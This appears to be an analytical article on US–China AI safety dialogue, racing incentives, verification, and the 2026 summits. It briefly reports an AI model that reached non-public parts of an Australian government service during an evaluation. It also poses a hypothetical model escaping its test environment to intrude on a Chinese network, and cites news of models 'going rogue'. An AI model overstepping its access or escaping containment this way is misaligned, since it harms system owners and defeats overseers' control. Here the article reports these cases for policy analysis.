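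Knight and Singer's other precedent, gene editing, is closer to AI in that a single scientist could cause an international crisis. In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of twin babies, hoping to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government praised the work at first, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children and set up a national ethics committee. On paper, many of its rules now match those in Europe and North America. China tightened its own law under foreign pressure and without a binding treaty, much as it would under AI safety in parallel. But Beijing might give up an important advantage over Washington if it slowed down its AI companies, which it did not do by banning gene-edited babies.

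### Confidence without trust

Sheehan wants talks to build each side's confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks. He thinks trust in the other side's intentions is both unrealistic and unnecessary. His plan doesn't rely on promises, because a government can promise to test its models and then not do it. If Chinese officials said that they took a danger "very seriously," the Americans couldn't take their word for it. But he thinks detailed talks often make it obvious whether the other side has put real thought and work into a problem.

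Dialogue works only if the participants know the subject. At the first official US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Knight and Singer blame this mismatch for the meeting's failure. They suggest including researchers who work outside government but have close ties to it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

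Some of the evidence is already public. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. Concordia AI, a research group whose annual report Jewish World Review cites, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The increase is a sign of interest, but it doesn't establish whether companies delay a release when a test goes badly. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee acting on it. He would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of China's interests to predict what China might do.

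Knowing more should help if each government has been imagining the worst about the other. But if the Americans learned that China was doing very little about a danger, officials who wanted to race would have a better argument.

### Learning from China's rules without copying them

The exchange would go both ways. Chinese regulators require AI models to be registered and tested, and they use technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. They built this system to control what AI puts online, and have since used it to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots. Safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are beginning to appear. Sheehan thinks the United States can learn from how the system works and how regulators keep revising it. He would not copy it, because many parts conflict with American values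 on free speech and state power over private companies.

Americans might borrow incident reporting from China, for example. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to design it. Americans could learn from China's experience which incidents are worth reporting and which reports nobody uses.

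Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes China's pre-release review of AI models as a content-control system that officials could easily adapt to restrict models for safety reasons. Officials could presumably turn a safety review into censorship as well. An American agency with the power to block models that help people make weapons could come under pressure to block models for their politics, so the law would have to define the permitted grounds narrowly.

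Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, opposed any cooperation with China on AI. They wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, in response to Biden's promise to work with competitors on AI. They argued that working with China would let the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road for AI." They pointed to a Chinese state system that uses AI to flag people for detention in Xinjiang, and counted 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries. They also feared cooperation would strengthen China's military.

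This is a good argument against helping China with facial recognition or letting it set the world's standards for surveillance. It is a weaker argument against AI safety in parallel, in which each country writes its own rules. Frederick and Denton suggest that cooperation may require a common vision of how to use the technology, but the United States and the Soviet Union had none when they discussed nuclear locks.

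Their objection is stronger when countries write standards together. Bucknall and colleagues, who rate protocols as the safest area for cooperation, acknowledge that states use standard-setting to promote their own interests. Chinese actors have pushed through favourable standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then used world trade rules to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such misuse the exception.

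Frederick and Denton want the United States to be more assertive in the bodies that set standards, which seems a sensible precaution. They also want American companies to release parts of their AI technology openly, so that others can find and fix possible misuses. But China's military could also study those releases, so this could give Beijing more technology than Sheehan's carefully limited exchanges would.

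### When both sides gain by racing

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes him in arguing that the two countries should discuss slowing down together. AI safety in parallel doesn't solve the problem Bessent raised. It works for precautions a country would take anyway, such as testing a model before its own citizens use it, but it can't make a country accept a disadvantage that is worth accepting only if its rival accepts it too.

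In the worked example, once losing is bad enough, each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so learning that the rival is careful doesn't change its choice. Better safety techniques would still help. If they cut every chance of catastrophe in the example by a quarter, two racing countries would face a 6 percent chance instead of 8. But the lower danger would also make racing more tempting, and it would become the better choice once losing was worse than about −130, instead of −200.

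Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too ambitious for the talks, and would consider red lines and limits on releases only after the two sides had built a minimum of trust. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient."

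An agreement to slow down would need a limit each side could check and a way to detect a breach early enough to respond. Otherwise a country could keep racing while its rival slowed down. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the most likely method is to track the use of computing power. Their model is the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements.

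Tracking computing power could show whether a company had trained a model larger than the agreement allowed, but not whether it had tested the model properly. A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. Brundage and Werner themselves note that DeepSeek's R1 outperformed several top American models with a fraction of the computing power.

Checking compliance has risks, and Bucknall and colleagues said in 2025 that the methods were still at an early stage. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems as well as its chips. A country that helped design the equipment might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed type and resolution, so each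 knew in advance how much the others could see.

Cuéllar and Sheehan consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to share, and think each side would trust the tools more if it had helped build them. The United States and China could therefore start this work before either agreed to any limit. They would lose little if no agreement followed, and without the research they would have no reliable way to check compliance with one.

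## Reception and US–China relations on AI since 2023

Few people seem to have responded to the essay in print. Foreign Policy's editors summarized it in their introduction to the issue, and Transformer quoted its opening answer three years later, but these mentions are weak evidence of influence. MacCarthy and Schonander took up an idea from Sheehan's 2026 article on AI safety in parallel, not from this essay.

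American officials now talk about AI in similar terms. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with China as a way to guard against shared risks (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says*, 2026). CNAS had asked both countries for ground rules on AI accidents a year before Cuéllar and Sheehan's essay, so Bessent didn't necessarily get the idea from them. The events of 2026 are a more likely explanation. Sheehan and Zhuang, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), describe months of news stories about AI models "going rogue," after which the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development.

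### Later critics of the race frame

Critics since 2023 have attacked the race frame for different reasons, and some of those reasons conflict.

Some think China isn't racing the US for global dominance in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the story of such a race largely "a fiction." A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of this story circulate almost entirely in the West. On this account, there is a real race to AGI, but it is mostly among American companies.

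Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, helped investigate who had spread the story. Transformer based much of its article on the resulting paper, which traces how the technology industry has used the race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The industry probably isn't running a single campaign, because export controls reduce chipmakers' sales but protect the companies that build models.

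Like the companies, government officials saw AI as a race with China. In January 2025, Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China." According to their account, also quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but calculated every risk to keep China from winning that race. The Biden administration had also opened official talks with Beijing on AI.

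The claim that China isn't racing is also weaker than it was. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training." Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea." The writer has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, Americans are no longer the only ones racing to AGI, though the Chinese government may not share the companies' ambitions.

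Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Jim Mitre make a different objection in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they count at least five races with China. The United States is competing to innovate, to bring AI into its national security agencies, to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that other countries use. Building the most capable model first wouldn't decide the other races.

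Kahl and Mitre still want their country to win, so they are correcting the race frame more than rejecting it. But their correction matters for the worked example, in which racing became the better choice only once losing was worse than −200, because a country loses less by losing one of five races than by losing the only one. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, goes further. According to its subtitle, neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

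A third objection, from Rendall and colleagues, is that a race to superintelligence would be too dangerous to run even if one side could win it, partly because humanity might lose control of AI altogether. This objection is the closest to Cuéllar and Sheehan's argument, which also doesn't depend on China's intentions or on whether the race has one finish line or several.

### The case for staying ahead

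American policy moved toward competition instead. On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan." According to Foreign Affairs, the plan is based on the assumption that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. This assumption resembles the column of the worked example in which losing is worth −500.

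The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* blames the plan's approach on "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism." This is an odd explanation, since the Soviet Union competed in both the space race and the nuclear arms race without being capitalist. A simpler explanation is that two powerful states that fear each other often compete for anything that might decide a war.

In November 2026, Bessent defended the American lead more specifically, arguing that it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He has a point, because a defender with a better model than the attacker can look for weaknesses first and repair them.

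But a lead does not protect a country from its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The damage was apparently small, but the incident involved a leading American company's model and an American ally's government system.

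Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, defends the U.S. lead in AI as a means to safety. In a September 2026 essay that Sheehan and Zhuang discuss, he called for the industry to slow the development of new models, and warned that America's ability to do so "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian governments. He therefore wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms that these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

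Like Cuéllar and Sheehan, Amodei wants both a US lead over China and safety, but his plan makes safety depend on the lead. A short lead would allow only a short slowdown in AI development, unless China slowed down too.

### What the two governments have agreed

Official contact on AI has been irregular, with most of it in 2026.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First official dialogue on AI |
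| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Both affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to set up a dialogue between the governments |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York | First discussion of AI within the trade consultations |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents, with the next dialogue due by November |
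| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

The Geneva talks are usually considered a failure. Singer (2026), writing as Trump's Beijing visit began, hoped the next dialogue would go better than its predecessors. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety after Geneva, but also credits the talks with a later agreement, most likely the one on nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes among its hopeful examples Xi's public agreement that AI should not control such weapons. The Geneva talks, though awkward, may therefore have helped the two sides find something they could both accept, even if neither gave up much.

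After the May 2026 summit, Bessent named the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of its three most important achievements. The talks seem to have begun since then. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Within a week, the White House promised that the two sides would hold the dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both governments spoke of a further session, so they probably counted New York as the first.

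Sheehan wanted to keep bargaining over chips out of the dialogue, but the setting in New York makes that harder. AI came up there in the eighth round of a negotiation over tariffs and trade, and the officials in the room were trade negotiators. They may keep the subjects separate, but they could easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. In a commentary for Carnegie, Jeffrey Prescott wrote that the summit might come to be seen as "a fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action.

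Whether Prescott is right depends on what the summit could have achieved. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026), neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he still intended to outpace China. With both leaders against a slowdown, better preparation could hardly have produced one, but it could have produced a more detailed plan for the incident channel.

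As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, the two governments had not told the public who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese company's network, the US government would have to decide within hours whether to admit it, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The channel would help only if both governments had thought about those decisions beforehand.

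The White House calls the two governments' AI forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that both leaders preferred the term, while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

A larger discrepancy followed the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the two would "do some joint guardrails." In September he had been reluctant to add any because he feared losing the American lead.

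Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second might let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version they accepted, or whether they accepted the same one.

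Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting still went ahead, which suggests that new chip controls need not end the talks. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

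### How Chinese views have changed

Cooperation also depends on whether Beijing fears the same accidents as Washington. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024), Sheehan found that AI safety had become a higher priority for the Chinese government but remained tied to geopolitics and the desire for technological progress. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino," a large and obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI listed the statement as a promising sign, which it is, but a speech to foreigners in Davos is weak evidence of what officials do at home.

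Domestic documents are better evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites Sheehan on updated guidance in which an important Chinese technical committee publicly and realistically described the weaknesses of Chinese models. In one evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

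On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published a stronger warning that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

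Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering," and Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, had called it a "Cold War script." Some Americans concluded from these reactions that China had refused any cooperation on safety.

Sheehan and Zhuang read the episode differently. They point out that the official attacks focused on what Amodei had written about China and hardly mentioned slowing down. They argue that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the party will respond to the attack. Events in June and July support this reading. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had all said that safety might require a slower pace. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government issued no rebuke. However, Amodei's essay may have drawn a response simply because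 it was more prominent.

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, much like the scepticism in the United States. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in slowing down as one response. These accounts are hard to check, and Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea.

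This complicates Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't. China has not offered to pause, so he is right for now. But Trump also opposed a slowdown, so an official in Beijing could have made the same argument about Washington. Neither government can learn whether the other would accept a limit until one of them proposes it, preferably without also proposing to hold the other back.

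### How long a lead would last

Sheehan says most of the gap between Chinese and American models has closed since 2023, though he thinks American companies have recently regained some of their advantage.

The gap in hardware is wider. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, and a shortage of good chips could widen the gap in models again.

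The length of the lead matters a great deal for a plan like Amodei's. If the lead were three months, to take a figure for illustration, it would be gone in that time if American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies continued at their present pace. With a lead of two or three years, as in 2023, the same pause could have lasted eight to twelve times as long. A pause might in practice last somewhat longer than the lead, since Chinese developers who learn from American models by distillation would have nothing new to copy. Tighter chip controls might extend it further. But a government that expects to use its lead to make AI safe has to do the work in that time, and nobody yet knows how long it will take.

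A narrow gap also makes racing more tempting, because a little extra haste might change who wins, which is unlikely when one country is far ahead. Both governments know this. In the worked example, racing alone raised a country's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If a closer contest increased that gain to twenty points, racing would become the better choice even if losing did much less harm.

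The narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI weakens Cuéllar and Sheehan's hope of a lasting American lead more than it weakens their claim about shared risk. If the gap stays narrow, a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model could soon appear in a Chinese model that anyone can download. American companies couldn't recall that model, even if they restricted their own. Washington therefore has a direct interest in how well Chinese developers test their models before release, whichever country is ahead.
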